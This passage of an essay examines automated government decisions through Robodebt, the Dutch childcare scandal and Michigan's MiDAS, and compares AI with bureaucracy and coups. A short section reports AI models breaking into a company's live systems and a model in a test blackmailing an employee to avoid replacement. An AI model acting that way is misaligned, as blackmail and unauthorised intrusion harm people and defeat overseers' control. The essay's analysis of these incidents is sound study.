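The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) also recommended that Australia consider a single legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear route to review, published algorithms and a body to audit them. UTS's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response* records that the government accepted these proposals. An opinion article in The New Daily (2026) complains that nothing has changed since, and that when people challenge some newer automated assessments, the reviewer can only send the case back for another automated assessment. If so, the reviewer has less power than the tribunal did under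 Robodebt.

Terry Carney is a former tribunal member whose criticisms of averaging helped to prompt the 2018 legal advice. He argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms improve the protection of individual rights but do little about the structural causes of such disasters.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority helps parents pay for childcare, usually in advance, and parents must pay part of the cost themselves. From the mid-2000s, the authority interpreted the law to mean that a parent who could not prove they had paid their full share was entitled to nothing. For example, if childcare cost €10,000 and a parent could prove paying only €800 of their €1,000 share, the authority might demand back the whole €9,000 it had contributed.

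Enforcement became harsher after 2013, when television journalists revealed that Bulgarian gangs had been claiming Dutch benefits with false addresses. Parliament demanded action, and the government expected the money recovered to cover the cost of the extra anti-fraud work. Investigators sometimes suspected a childcare agency of fraud and stopped payments to all the parents who used it. If officials decided that a parent had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, they could refuse to let the parent repay in instalments.

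The Dutch tax authority used software to help choose which childcare benefit applications officials would examine. A model that learned from past cases scored applications for the risk of error, and not having Dutch nationality raised the score. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), officials reviewed the high-scoring applications without knowing why they had been flagged. The Dutch privacy regulator found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

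Parents could go to court, but until October 2019 the country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule. Here too, people inside and outside the administration saw the problem early. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, advised that it had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. That year the National Ombudsman reached a similar conclusion about 232 families. Unlike the Australian Ombudsman, he got the facts right, but he could only recommend compensation, and the families waited years for it.

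Tens of thousands of parents suffered, and many lost their homes or jobs. Courts placed more than a thousand children from affected families in care, although researchers disagree about whether the debts caused this. A parliamentary committee concluded in *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020) that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law, and it criticised parliament and the courts too. The government promised each victim at least €30,000 and resigned in January 2021. Two months later the prime minister, Mark Rutte, won an election, and he led the next government. Prosecutors had already declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority.

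### Michigan's fraud detector

The US state of Michigan wanted a system for unemployment benefits that needed fewer staff and caught more fraud. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), in use from October 2013, found people guilty of fraud as well as accusing them of owing money, as Robodebt did. When its records did not match, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer used. If nobody replied in time, MiDAS could decide without any staff involvement that the claimant had committed fraud. Michigan then demanded repayment and a penalty of up to four times the amount.

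MiDAS also made Robodebt's mistake of averaging income. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) covers a batch of cases in which staff had some involvement. The agency had originally averaged wages that employers reported quarterly in 72 per cent of the cases it reversed in this batch.

The best-known figure about MiDAS, that it was wrong 93 per cent of the time, comes from a review of only some of the 53,633 cases it had flagged (Michigan Public, *State review*, 2016). The State of Michigan later finished checking 40,195 fraud findings that the computer had made alone and nobody had appealed, and it reversed 85 per cent of them. A reversal did not always mean that the claimant owed nothing, since people can be overpaid through an honest mistake.

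Even when an investigator was involved, thousands of accusations were later reversed. The state also reviewed 22,589 cases that the computer had passed to an investigator. WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) reports about 44,000 reversals across both groups. Subtracting the reversals in cases the computer handled alone leaves roughly 10,000, or 44 per cent of the cases that an investigator had handled. Investigators may have received harder cases, so the two groups' reversal rates are not directly comparable.

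Appeals resolved 4,955 fraud cases from this period, about 7 per cent of the total, while the accused did not appeal in the other 62,784. The state's own review overturned 70 per cent of the unappealed cases, though an official who judged MiDAS by its appeals would have thought that nearly everyone accepted its findings. People may have failed to appeal partly because they did not understand the accusation. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that the state's auditor found the agency needed to explain better why it was accusing people.

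Michigan stopped deciding fraud cases by computer alone in August 2015 and refunded US$20.8 million after its review. In 2022 the state's Supreme Court allowed victims to seek damages, and the state agreed to pay them another US$20 million.

### Law, targets, proof and software

Governments used software in all three scandals, but the software did not make the decisions wrong. Australia tried a manual version of Robodebt in 2015, in which staff raised debts from the same tax data when people did not respond. The rule would have produced the false debt in the example above whether a computer or a clerk did the division. With software, the department went from investigating about 20,000 files a year to sending 20,000 letters a week, roughly fifty times as many. Because the department was trying to do without staff, an accused person also had fewer people to talk to.

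Reversing the burden of proof did more of the damage than the inaccurate averages. When officers had to confirm a debt before collecting it, an inaccurate average wasted some of their time but rarely cost anyone else money. Once the accused had to disprove the debt, the department could claim a mistaken debt just by sending a letter, and the recipient had to spend weeks correcting it. Dutch parents and unemployed people in Michigan were in much the same position.

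Savings targets help explain why officials did not put the checks back. Robodebt's savings forecast depended on raising hundreds of thousands of debts with hardly any staff, so a version that checked each debt properly could not have met the forecast. Officials who admitted the problem would have had to tell ministers that most of the savings did not exist. The target also gave officials a reason to count money demanded as money saved, as Campbell's law would predict.

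Robodebt broke Australian law from the start, so enforcing the law would have stopped it. Dutch courts enforced a rule that was itself cruel, so they could rule in favour of an official who had ruined a family. Keeping government software within the law would therefore prevent another Robodebt, but not necessarily the kind of harm done in the Netherlands.

Three scandals cannot show that this combination always leads to disaster, because people know about these cases because they went wrong. In the Dutch child benefit system, by contrast, a computer also makes most of the decisions, but it uses official birth records and lets parents check the application first. The system mostly pays people rather than demanding money back, so a mistake is less likely to ruin someone who misses a letter.

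### What it means that Robodebt needed no AI

The three scandals are poor evidence about dangers peculiar to AI, such as a model that nobody can fully explain. Robodebt matched records and divided one number by another, and a lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* says it was "not technically an AI system". Only the Dutch scandal involved a model that learned from data, and there people applied the rule that caused most of the harm.

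These cases are better evidence for a critic who blames the institutions, because a government with far more capable software could still ignore its tribunals or make people disprove its accusations.

AI might remove one cause, though. Australia stopped checking with employers because checking took staff time, but an AI system could read payslips and write to thousands of employers cheaply. A government that wanted to could use AI this way to return the burden of proof to the state and still keep some of its savings. Bill Browne argues in The Point's *AI has been a flimsy excuse for government laziness, underfunding and secrecy* (2026) that even an early chatbot could have spotted the flaw in Robodebt. That is probably true, but lawyers in the department's own portfolio had pointed out the flaw before the scheme began, and a warning from an AI system would have been just as easy to leave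 in draft.

### The officials whom computers replace

Defenders of automation can reply that this compares computers with an ideal official, when real officials are often inconsistent or prejudiced. The Dutch grants officers who gave women less money did so without any software. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag studied how American immigration judges decided asylum claims. One judge in Miami granted asylum to 5 per cent of Colombian applicants, while another in the same building granted it to 88 per cent. Judges did not choose their cases, so the applicants are unlikely to have differed that much. Applicants rejected by the first judge could appeal, but they would have had a much better chance with the second.

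Software at least treats identical cases the same way. Bovens and Zouridis cite research in which the legal quality of decisions rose considerably when they were fully supported by expert systems, which are programs that apply written rules.

The best-known evidence that an algorithm can also judge better than people is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a 2018 study of bail by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. Judges in New York City had to decide whether an arrested person was likely to return to court. Kleinberg and his colleagues used records from the city to train an algorithm to predict this from the defendant's record and current charge. Judges had released nearly half of the 1 per cent of defendants whom the algorithm rated riskiest, and more than half of those released then failed to appear.

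Comparing judges with an algorithm is difficult because nobody knows whether a defendant who stayed in jail would have returned to court. Kleinberg and colleagues got round this partly by relying on the fact that some judges were much more lenient than others with similar defendants. They started with the people whom lenient judges had released and used the algorithm to select which of them to jail, until the number jailed matched that of a strict judge. They could then check how many of the remaining defendants had missed court. They estimated that an algorithm could reduce missed appearances by up to 25 per cent without jailing more people, or jail up to 42 per cent fewer people without more missed appearances. It could do so while jailing a smaller share of black and Hispanic defendants.

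This was a simulation, and real courts have seen smaller benefits. In 2011, Kentucky began requiring its judges to consider risk scores. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson found that the judges released somewhat more people at first but gradually returned to their earlier practices.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Eli Ben-Michael, Kosuke Imai and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge received a risk score and a recommendation in randomly chosen cases and decided the others without them. The recommendations did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, and replacing the judge with either the score or a language model would have made them worse. The score was a simple points system and the language model is now out of date, so the trial is weak evidence about the best current AI. But it does show that, although one algorithm succeeded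 on old records in New York, another may not help a judge elsewhere.

Bail also suits an algorithm unusually well, because the court can see whether a released defendant turns up. In welfare, the record of who committed fraud usually consists of earlier officials' decisions. A model trained in 2015 on Michigan's files would have learned to repeat MiDAS's mistakes, and would have looked accurate in tests on more of the same files.

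Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation, and it consulted outside experts and tested the model for bias. According to a 2025 investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, an early version wrongly flagged immigrants more often than Dutch citizens. The city corrected this and tried the model on real applications in 2023. In that trial, the model wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding the applications that needed investigation.

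Amsterdam abandoned Smart Check after the pilot. Australia had run pilots too, but it launched Robodebt nationally without properly evaluating them.

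## Is an AI system like a bureaucracy?

In the welfare scandals, ordinary bureaucracies used software. Some writers argue that an AI system is itself a kind of bureaucracy, or that companies and ministries were a kind of AI long before computers. If they are right, many of the old arguments about officials apply directly to AI.

### The governing machine

On 28 December 1948, the Dominican friar Dominique Dubarle reviewed Norbert Wiener's *Cybernetics* in the newspaper *Le Monde*. Wiener, an American mathematician, had just named the science of control and communication that Stafford Beer later applied to companies. Dubarle thought this science might lead to a *machine à gouverner*, a governing machine. The machine would collect information about production and markets, add what psychologists know about average behaviour, and calculate how a situation would probably develop.

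In the translation that opens *The Cybernetic Hypothesis*, Dubarle imagined the machine making up for the failings of ordinary politics, "for better or worse, who knows?" But he feared that it would make the state the best-informed player in every game. He wrote that Thomas Hobbes's all-powerful Leviathan was "a pleasant joke" beside such a state. The subtitle of Triclot's *La machine à gouverner* (2010) calls this vision a dystopia. In *Vocabulaire et controverses autour de la cybernétique et du transhumain, années 1960-1970*, Moatti (2017) finds the article less alarmist than a similar warning from 2014. He also notes that Dubarle expected reasoning about probabilities to replace exact schemes, which was a good guess, since today's language models are statistical.

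Wiener, in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, answered that the machine was far too crude to take control of humanity, because it could not cope with the variety of human situations. He saw a greater danger in people using such machines, "helpless by themselves", to increase their control over everyone else. He added that politicians could do much the same without a machine, using methods as indifferent to people as if a machine had devised them.

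Wiener also compared organisations directly with machines, calling bureaus, armies and corporations "machines of flesh and blood" in which people serve as cogs and levers. He argued that people who rely on either kind of machine will get the right answers only if they ask the right questions. Unlike his reassurance, this warning about the people who use machines did not depend on how crude machines were in 1950.

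### Companies as slow AI

By 2017 some researchers and technology executives feared that a very capable AI might harm everyone by pursuing a trivial goal. In the standard example, a machine told to make paper clips turns the whole world into paper clips. That December the science fiction writer Charles Stross told a hackers' congress in Leipzig that such AIs already existed. He described companies as old, slow AIs that have to make money to survive, whatever their founders intended, and that replace their employees much as a body replaces its cells.

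Ted Chiang, another science fiction writer, made a similar argument in BuzzFeed News the same month. Elon Musk had imagined a strawberry-picking AI that covers the world in strawberry fields. Chiang wrote that technology start-ups already try to grow without limit and destroy their competitors. He said governments had to restrain companies because companies lacked the insight into themselves to ask, as a person might, whether more strawberries were worth the damage. He concluded that Silicon Valley's executives feared AI because they expected it to behave like their own companies.

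Scott Alexander replied in January 2018 with the essay "Maybe the Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers". He objected to treating a danger from actual machines as a disguised worry about capitalism. Explaining why executives fear AI does not show that they are wrong, just as Skinner did not answer his critics by explaining their anger. The fear is also older than Silicon Valley's start-ups, since the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in the 1960s about machines that would design still better machines.

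Chiang's comparison may support the people he criticised. If a company full of decent people can do great harm by pursuing a narrow goal, an AI system with no people in it might do so too.

Some people who compare AI with older institutions don't think those institutions have goals. Programmable Mutter's *Understanding AI as a social technology* quotes a 2010 essay in which the statistician Cosma Shalizi described markets and bureaucracies as vast, inhuman systems for processing information. Shalizi wrote that they had a "drive" to expand, but avoided the words "agenda" and "purpose" because they were too human. This is more cautious than Stross's version because it allows for an organisation moving in a direction that nobody in it chose.

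### Five differences

A difference between AI and bureaucracy matters here only if it changes how people come to harm or how they can put things right, and at least five differences do.

An AI system is much faster than a bureaucracy. A ministry of clerks may need months to carry out a bad plan, which gives people time to object. Robodebt, Australia's automated welfare debt recovery scheme, removed much of that delay.

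Operators can also copy a model exactly. Suppose 500 clerks each handle 200 claims, and each clerk has a 2 per cent chance of misreading a new rule. On average, ten clerks will misread it and 2,000 of the 100,000 claimants will get a wrong decision. Now suppose 500 copies of one model do the work, and the model has the same 2 per cent chance of misreading the rule. There is a 2 per cent chance that all 100,000 claimants get a wrong decision, and otherwise none do. The expected number of wrong decisions is still 2,000, but a claimant can't get a second opinion from another copy. However, a mistake that affects everyone is easier to notice, and one correction can stop it.

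A bureaucracy needs people to staff it, and they can stall, resign or testify. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies and states have stayed aligned with human interests only because they needed people to take part. If so, even the worst governments of the past faced a constraint that a government run by AI might escape.

A model's goals are harder to determine than an organisation's. Parliament can write a ministry's duties into a statute, but developers train a language model by adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs score well. The model may learn tendencies that nobody wrote down and that appear only in new situations. Officials drift from their stated aims too, as the coastal patrols in Vietnam did, but an investigator can ask them what they were trying to do.

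An AI system is harder to question than an official but easier to test. A court can question an official under oath, whereas researchers still cannot explain much of what happens inside a large model. But an auditor can give a model the same application a thousand times and change only the applicant's nationality, while an official cannot decide the same case again as if for the first time. That test would quickly have shown that the Dutch childcare model treated applicants differently by nationality, but only somebody with access to the model could have run it.

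### High-tech modernism

Applicants usually have no such access, and may not even know how a model has classified them. Farrell and Fourcade (2023), in *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, adapt James C. Scott's phrase "high modernism" to describe this kind of classification. They argue that machine learning sorts people as bureaucracy did, but while a nineteenth-century office used a few broad categories, such as married and unmarried, machine learning can create thousands of narrow ones and revise them as people respond. Netflix, for example, sorts its viewers into more than two thousand "microcommunities", and every film a viewer chooses may change where they belong.

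People who know about a category can dispute its definition or deny that they belong in it, and officials sometimes change it as a result. Until the 1970s, American lenders routinely judged borrowers by characteristics such as sex and race, and refused loans across whole neighbourhoods that were poor and mostly black. Farrell and Fourcade point out that anyone could see this on a map. After the law banned such discrimination, lenders turned to scores for each individual. Later they adopted machine learning, which can use signals as weak as the average charge of a phone's battery.

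The change makes it harder for people to act together. Women had an obvious reason to campaign together when a bank refused them for being women, but people refused because of their battery charge and three hundred other signals do not know they have anything in common.

But the old system was less visible than this contrast suggests. Asylum seekers in Miami could not know how much their chances depended on the judge until researchers compared the records. Researchers could study a lender's algorithm the same way if the lender released its data. Individual scores probably also helped some borrowers, such as unmarried women who had always repaid their debts. People may therefore get fairer decisions and still lose some of their power to contest them.

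### Large models as summaries of other people's work

The fullest argument that AI resembles bureaucracy is Farrell and Shalizi's 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. It starts from Herbert Simon's view that people cannot process enough information to find the best solution to most problems, so they "satisfice", or settle for one that is good enough. They also build institutions that do part of their thinking by directing their attention and dividing up complicated work.

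Farrell and Shalizi describe these institutions using the term "coarse-graining", which in complexity science means a simplified description that keeps what seems important and discards the rest. Macaques, for example, exchange signals of submission that give the troop a rough ranking of who would beat whom, so no monkey has to remember every fight. The price of tin, a census category and an opinion poll all simplify much larger societies.

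*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) describes a large language model as a coarse-grained summary of an enormous amount of text, which people can use by asking for things in ordinary language. It gives the example of someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application. The applicant is drawing on letters by thousands of earlier applicants, even though they seem to be dealing with a machine. The paper therefore calls the technology social, like markets and bureaucracies.

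Every coarse-graining leaves something out, and some people gain from that. In nineteenth-century Chicago, the grain trade sorted wheat into broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. This helped honest traders, but the owners of grain elevators could mix just enough good grain into poor grain to sell it all at the higher grade. Farmers felt cheated but had difficulty explaining how. Farrell and Shalizi expect people harmed by AI to find this even harder, because they may have no word for what a model leaves out.

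Farrell and Shalizi use this account to criticise the idea that AI could simply replace officials. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) suggest that one vast AGI system might carry out all of a government's tasks, or that separate AGI agents might weigh trade-offs dispassionately, rather like Weber's ideal officials. They also warn that such a state could become harder to understand and threaten liberty. Farrell and Shalizi argue that this view wrongly treats bureaucracy as a faulty means of passing orders from leaders to the people who carry them out. They think the same mistake encouraged Elon Musk's DOGE project.

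Officials also have to work out what their orders mean. Simon's examples include the Work Projects Administration, an American jobs agency of the 1930s, which had to choose between stimulating the economy and giving the unemployed immediate help. During the Second World War, the War Production Board had to balance military and civilian needs. Conflicts like these come up at every level, so officials keep adjusting their aims as they work. Farrell and Shalizi borrow the phrase "you can't optimize a trade-off" from the computer scientist Ben Recht to make this point.

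That claim is too strong if taken literally. Software can optimise a trade-off once somebody has decided how much each goal counts, as with the disability benefit. An AI system can even propose how much each goal should count, but adopting its proposal is still a political choice.

Farrell and Shalizi also expect AI to handle unusual cases badly, because developers train it to do well on average. When a claim fits no category, an official may rethink the rule, while a model may assign the claim to the nearest category with high confidence. Similarly, software that sorts thousands of public comments by theme may miss the one that reports a problem nobody had thought of.

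But a model's work on rare cases should be compared with an overworked official's work on them, not with the model's own work on common ones. The official may see a particular kind of odd case once in a career, while a model may have learned from hundreds. The trade-off within one model also doesn't show how well a better model would handle both kinds of case.

They do expect some benefits. AI could combine papers in a Nebraska field office with statistics from Florida and national data in Washington, which would ease the problem Hayek described. It could also translate between the jargons of the American armed services, whose different terms can cause serious coordination failures. But the terms sometimes differ for good reasons, which a smooth translation would hide.

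People will also adapt to the new system. Chinese provincial officials have long manipulated the economic figures their superiors use to judge them. If those superiors start relying on AI-written reports, the officials can shape the documents that the AI reads. Farrell and Shalizi make a "hesitant bet" that a bureaucracy with language models will be harder to control than its supporters hope and its critics fear.

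### When the catalogue acts

The weakest part of this account is its denial that large models are agents. In 2025, Farrell and colleagues wrote that language models were no more like intelligent agents than library card catalogues were. Shalizi (2025), in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, called them more a form of information retrieval than minds. Farrell and colleagues accepted that an artificial system might one day act on a changing world, revise its picture of that world and form new goals, but thought that existing systems were very far from this.

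By late 2026, companies were running language models as agents. Unlike a card catalogue, these agents can plan their own steps and use software tools to carry out long tasks. OpenAI's models had broken into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In an earlier Anthropic test set in a fictional company, a model blackmailed an employee to avoid being replaced.

*The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer, 2026), an essay written with Nobel Suhendra, defends part of the older view. It argues that such incidents show the limits of the models' intelligence rather than a rebellion. People who keep running into obstacles can ask whether their plan still makes sense. On this account, a language model is a "plot extender" that continues whatever story its instructions have begun and cannot detect that the story has become absurd.

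Even if that is the right explanation, the company whose systems a model enters needs protection just as much. The explanation also makes AI look more like what critics of bureaucracy describe. Arendt thought she saw this failure to question a plan in Eichmann, but the airport staff who shredded the squirrels are a better example. Archer accepts that people often act this way, but thinks they can stop and take responsibility for what they are doing, and that a language model cannot.

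Wiener's assurance that machines are helpless by themselves is therefore out of date. Much of Farrell and Shalizi's argument still applies, because an AI agent also works from a simplified picture and faces conflicts between goals that nobody has ranked. But their approach focuses mainly on which people gain from a technology, and with an agent someone also has to find out what the system itself is trying to do.

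The two views may be compatible. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, suggest that AGI may arrive as societies of agents that can do more together than any single model. Such a society would be structured like a bureaucracy, with many units each doing part of the work. Dennis Thompson's problem of many hands would then arise among agents that no court can punish, and investigators would have to trace each decision back to the people who set up the agents.

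### Would AI make officials easier to check?

Nick Caputo is more hopeful about combining AI with bureaucracy, which he defines as "society's system for perceiving, reasoning, deciding, and remembering at scale". In the essay that Broughel answers, Caputo argues that AI could improve all four functions, so bureaucracy may grow alongside it. Caputo and Broughel both reject a proposal by Séb Krier, one of Bullock's co-authors, that personal AI agents could replace many shared rules by negotiating with one another.

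Caputo also thinks AI could make bureaucracy "scrutable", or easier for outsiders to examine. For instance, a citizen might ask an agency's system what evidence supports a new rule, instead of reading thousands of pages.

Broughel objects that the reasons an agency gives for a rule may not be its real ones. Under a 1946 American law, agencies must invite comments on a proposed rule, consider them and explain the rule they adopt. A court can strike the rule down if the agency ignored a significant comment. Agencies therefore have good reason to write a convincing defence, even when officials made the decision outside this process. AI would help them write a better one. Broughel thinks Caputo describes what government could produce without considering what officials want.

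A language model's explanation of its decision may also be unreliable, because it is newly generated text and not a record of the calculation that led to the decision. A citizen who asks the agency's system for its reasons may get a plausible account that doesn't describe the officials' motives or how the model reached its decision.

AI may also make the information that agencies receive less reliable. When a congressional watchdog surveyed 52 American regulatory offices, almost all reported that public comments had led to some substantive changes in their rules. Broughel argues that detailed comments were informative partly because they were expensive to write, which suggested that the sender had a real stake and knew the subject. AI makes expert-sounding comments almost free to produce, so they may no longer be good evidence of either.

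Fake comments were already a problem. New York's attorney general concluded that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 change to internet regulation were fabricated. If officials can't tell good comments from bad, they may discount them all, and then people with real knowledge have less reason to write. Broughel compares this to the economist George Akerlof's account of the used-car market, in which buyers who can't recognise a good car won't pay its full price, so the owners of good cars stop selling.

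There is some evidence that AI is already increasing the number of submissions. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 possible examples from 11 jurisdictions. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, largely blamed AI for a 55 per cent rise in cases in 2025. The cause is uncertain in many of the 84 examples, and only some of the plotted surges began around the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

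Some of the extra submissions may be good claims from people who could never afford a lawyer. Charging a fee is one of the quickest ways to reduce the number of submissions, but it may keep these people out again.

In a note published with Broughel's essay, Caputo accepts that incentives matter and that the law will probably have to change, but argues that Congress, the courts and the public could use AGI to oversee agencies directly. This is a serious answer because reading files has always been expensive, and AI could let a small charity or an opposition party search a collection as large as the Robodebt royal commission's.

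Overseers using AI would first need the right to see an agency's documents, which is why Weber wanted a parliament that could demand the files. Officials misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman about Robodebt, and an AI system that read only what they gave him would have done no better. Broughel also wants reforms that make agencies answer for results, since finding a mistake does not force anyone to correct it. Tribunal members found the mistake in Robodebt without AI, but the government kept averaging incomes.

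## Does replacing officials with AI weaken citizens' hold on the state?

No ruler can collect taxes or police a city alone, and the people who do this work can obstruct the government by refusing, delaying or talking to a journalist. Disobedient officials worried Weber, but on this argument their disobedience can protect the public. If AI takes over the work, a ruler may need fewer people's consent. Australia's Robodebt scheme went on raising unlawful debts after tribunal members had ruled against it, partly because it needed so few staff.

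### The Kapp Putsch

In March 1920 plotters used thousands of soldiers to take over Berlin's government buildings, but they could not get enough people to work for them.

The Treaty of Versailles required Germany to reduce its army, so the government ordered two brigades of volunteer soldiers to disband. General Walther von Lüttwitz, who commanded the troops around Berlin, refused to lose them and ordered one brigade to march on the capital. The defence minister asked the army's commanders to fight back, but nearly all refused to fire on fellow soldiers. The cabinet fled, and on 13 March Wolfgang Kapp, an official from East Prussia, declared himself chancellor.

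Arnold Brecht, a senior civil servant who was in the Chancellery that morning, describes the events in *Arnold Brecht on the Kapp Putsch in 1920* (Brecht, 1966). He remembered how feeble the decrees of the 1918 revolution had looked without an official stamp, so he put all the Chancellery's metal stamps in his overcoat. A man arrived with two soldiers carrying hand grenades and asked him to work for Chancellor Kapp. Brecht replied that somebody else was chancellor under the constitution. The man pointed out that Brecht had sworn an oath to the Kaiser and had then worked for the republic. Brecht answered that the lawful chancellor had told officials to make that change in 1918, but that nobody with authority had told them to work for Kapp, and then he walked out with the stamps.

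The Global Nonviolent Action Database records that Kapp also could not publish his manifesto, because the press office could find no typists or typewriters. Officials at the state bank would not sign for the money he needed, and the men he told to take it by force refused to become "official bank robbers". Meanwhile, a general strike stopped Berlin's trams and cut off its gas and electricity. Kapp's government threatened to execute the ringleaders, but the strike kept growing. On 17 March the Berlin security police demanded that Kapp resign, and he did.

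Sharp and Jenkins conclude in *The Anti-Coup* that seizing buildings gives plotters control of a state only if clerks, judges, printers and police then obey them. In their account of the 1961 revolt by French generals in Algeria, civil servants hid documents and loyal pilots flew two-thirds of the transport planes out of the rebels' reach. They also describe how the commander of an elite KGB unit refused to attack the Russian parliament during the Soviet coup of August 1991.

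It is hard to say how much officials contributed to the defeat of the Kapp Putsch in 1920. Brecht gives them as much credit as he gives the workers, and German History in Documents and Images also names both groups. But Brecht was one of those officials. Many other officials sympathised with Kapp and waited to see who would win, and the administration in the eastern provinces accepted him.

The freedom to refuse that Brecht used also helped the coup. Army commanders used it when they would not fire on the rebels, which left an elected government undefended.

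Brecht's comparison with Hitler's rise also suggests that officials offer better protection against an illegal takeover than against a ruler who comes to power lawfully. In 1920 they could side with the constitutional president against Kapp, but in 1933 the president himself had appointed Hitler. The new government dismissed Brecht within days. Officials may also offer little protection against an ordinary government that breaks the law. Australian officials kept Robodebt running for years, although they faced no threat of violence.

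### Would software have obeyed Kapp?

If AI had run Germany's ministries during Kapp's coup in 1920, access codes would have replaced Brecht's stamps, and Kapp would have needed the cooperation of only the few engineers who could reset the codes. The software would then have published his manifesto and released the bank's money.

The more people a plot needs, the less likely they are all to cooperate. Suppose each person has a 90 per cent chance of cooperating, independently of the others. If the plot needs thirty officials, the chance that all of them cooperate is 0.9 to the power of 30, or about 4 per cent. If it needs only three engineers, the chance is 0.9 cubed, or about 73 per cent.

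Real officials watch what their colleagues do, so obedience and refusal both spread, and a ruler can often replace the people who refuse. The calculation therefore exaggerates how much protection a large number of officials gives. Designers could also make software harder to capture, for instance by having the payment system reject a new government until parliament and the central bank had both approved it. But this safeguard works only as long as the people who can rewrite it choose not to. Kapp could have ignored the strikers only if AI had also run the trams and power stations.

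### Surveillance of officials

A ruler can use AI to weaken the bureaucracy's check on power without replacing any officials. In *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, Maria Nagawa argues that officials can resist abuses of power because politicians can't observe everything they do or think. If an official loses a file, for example, politicians may not know whether it was deliberate. Nagawa thinks AI is making officials easier to monitor, because states are collecting more data on their staff and AI tools can combine records that used to sit in separate systems. A leader could then identify and punish supposedly disloyal officials in large numbers. Nagawa wants democracies to update the laws that protect officials' independence.

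Such systems will make mistakes, and *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* argues that better engineering cannot remove the problem. A regime that predicts threats has to balance the risk of missing real ones against the risk of accusing loyal people, which is harder when real threats are rare. Suppose 100 of a state's 100,000 officials would leak a document. A system that detects 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 2 per cent of everyone else will flag 90 leakers and 1,998 innocent people, so only about one in 23 of those flagged would have leaked.

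That error rate may not bother a ruler who cares more about obedience than fairness. Dismissing everyone on the list would remove about 2 per cent of the state's staff, including nine-tenths of the leakers, and make those who remained more afraid. Finding the source of a past leak is also much easier than predicting future leaks, since access records may show who opened the document. Nagawa's concern therefore still holds despite the objection, though a regime that frightens its officials will probably also hear less bad news from them.

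### What DOGE did with AI

President Donald Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) on his first day back in office in January 2025. It took over the US Digital Service, a team that had helped agencies with technology. Elon Musk led DOGE in practice until he left that May.

Journalists found that DOGE was using AI to choose what the government should stop doing. ProPublica obtained the code of a tool that looked for contracts to cancel at the Department of Veterans Affairs. The tool gave a language model only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract, and the model valued some contracts at $34 million when they were worth about $35,000. The Washington Post reported on another tool, which DOGE hoped would help abolish about half of some 200,000 federal rules. At the housing department, that tool made decisions on more than 1,000 sections of regulation in under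 two weeks. An employee there told the paper that it had misread the law several times.

Other reports said that DOGE also used AI on federal staff. In February 2025, federal employees received an email telling them to list five things they had done in the past week. NBC News reported that an AI system would probably read the answers to assess whose jobs were necessary. In April, Reuters reported that political appointees had told managers at the Environmental Protection Agency that Musk's team was using AI to look for messages hostile to Trump or Musk. The agency denied using AI in personnel decisions. If what the managers heard was true, the monitoring was an early case of the surveillance Nagawa describes.

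Some officials refused to cooperate. The Associated Press reported that Michelle King, the acting head of the Social Security Administration, left after a dispute over DOGE's access to people's records. The administration quickly replaced her. Kapp had struggled to find people who would serve him because he had no lawful claim to office, but Trump had won an election and could lawfully appoint replacements.

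The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders complain in Schneier on Security's *AI in Government* that DOGE saved little and produced few examples of successful automation. They are critics of the project, but later figures from one agency also suggest that job cuts far outpaced automation. Independent Media Institute's *Ready or Not, AI Government is Already Here* (2026) reports that the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing, had cut nearly 40 per cent of its staff since October 2024. The agency had lost thousands of employees, and in April 2026 it announced plans to automate a million hours of work a year, equivalent to the work of about 500 full-time employees.

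### Whom should officials answer to?

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi trace DOGE partly to speculation about AGI. Shortly after Trump's second election victory, one of them asked someone close to the project whether firing so many experts would endanger national security. The person replied that AGI would arrive in 2026, so the government would have to eliminate most of those jobs anyway.

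Dean Ball, who went on to draft much of the Trump administration's AI plan, wrote that a chief executive's orders lose accuracy as they pass through layers of managers, but that a boss would soon be able to say "jump" and have millions of AI agents ask "how high?" He connected this to the "unitary executive", the theory that the president has complete control of the executive branch, and suggested that AI might make such control possible in practice.

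In Programmable Mutter's *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, Farrell distinguishes DOGE's thinkers from other people who want a faster government. DOGE's thinkers want officials to respond mainly to the people at the top, while the others want to free officials from detailed rules so that they can use their own judgement and respond to the public. Farrell points out that a technology for removing disobedient officials would be as useful to the Chinese Communist Party as to an American president.

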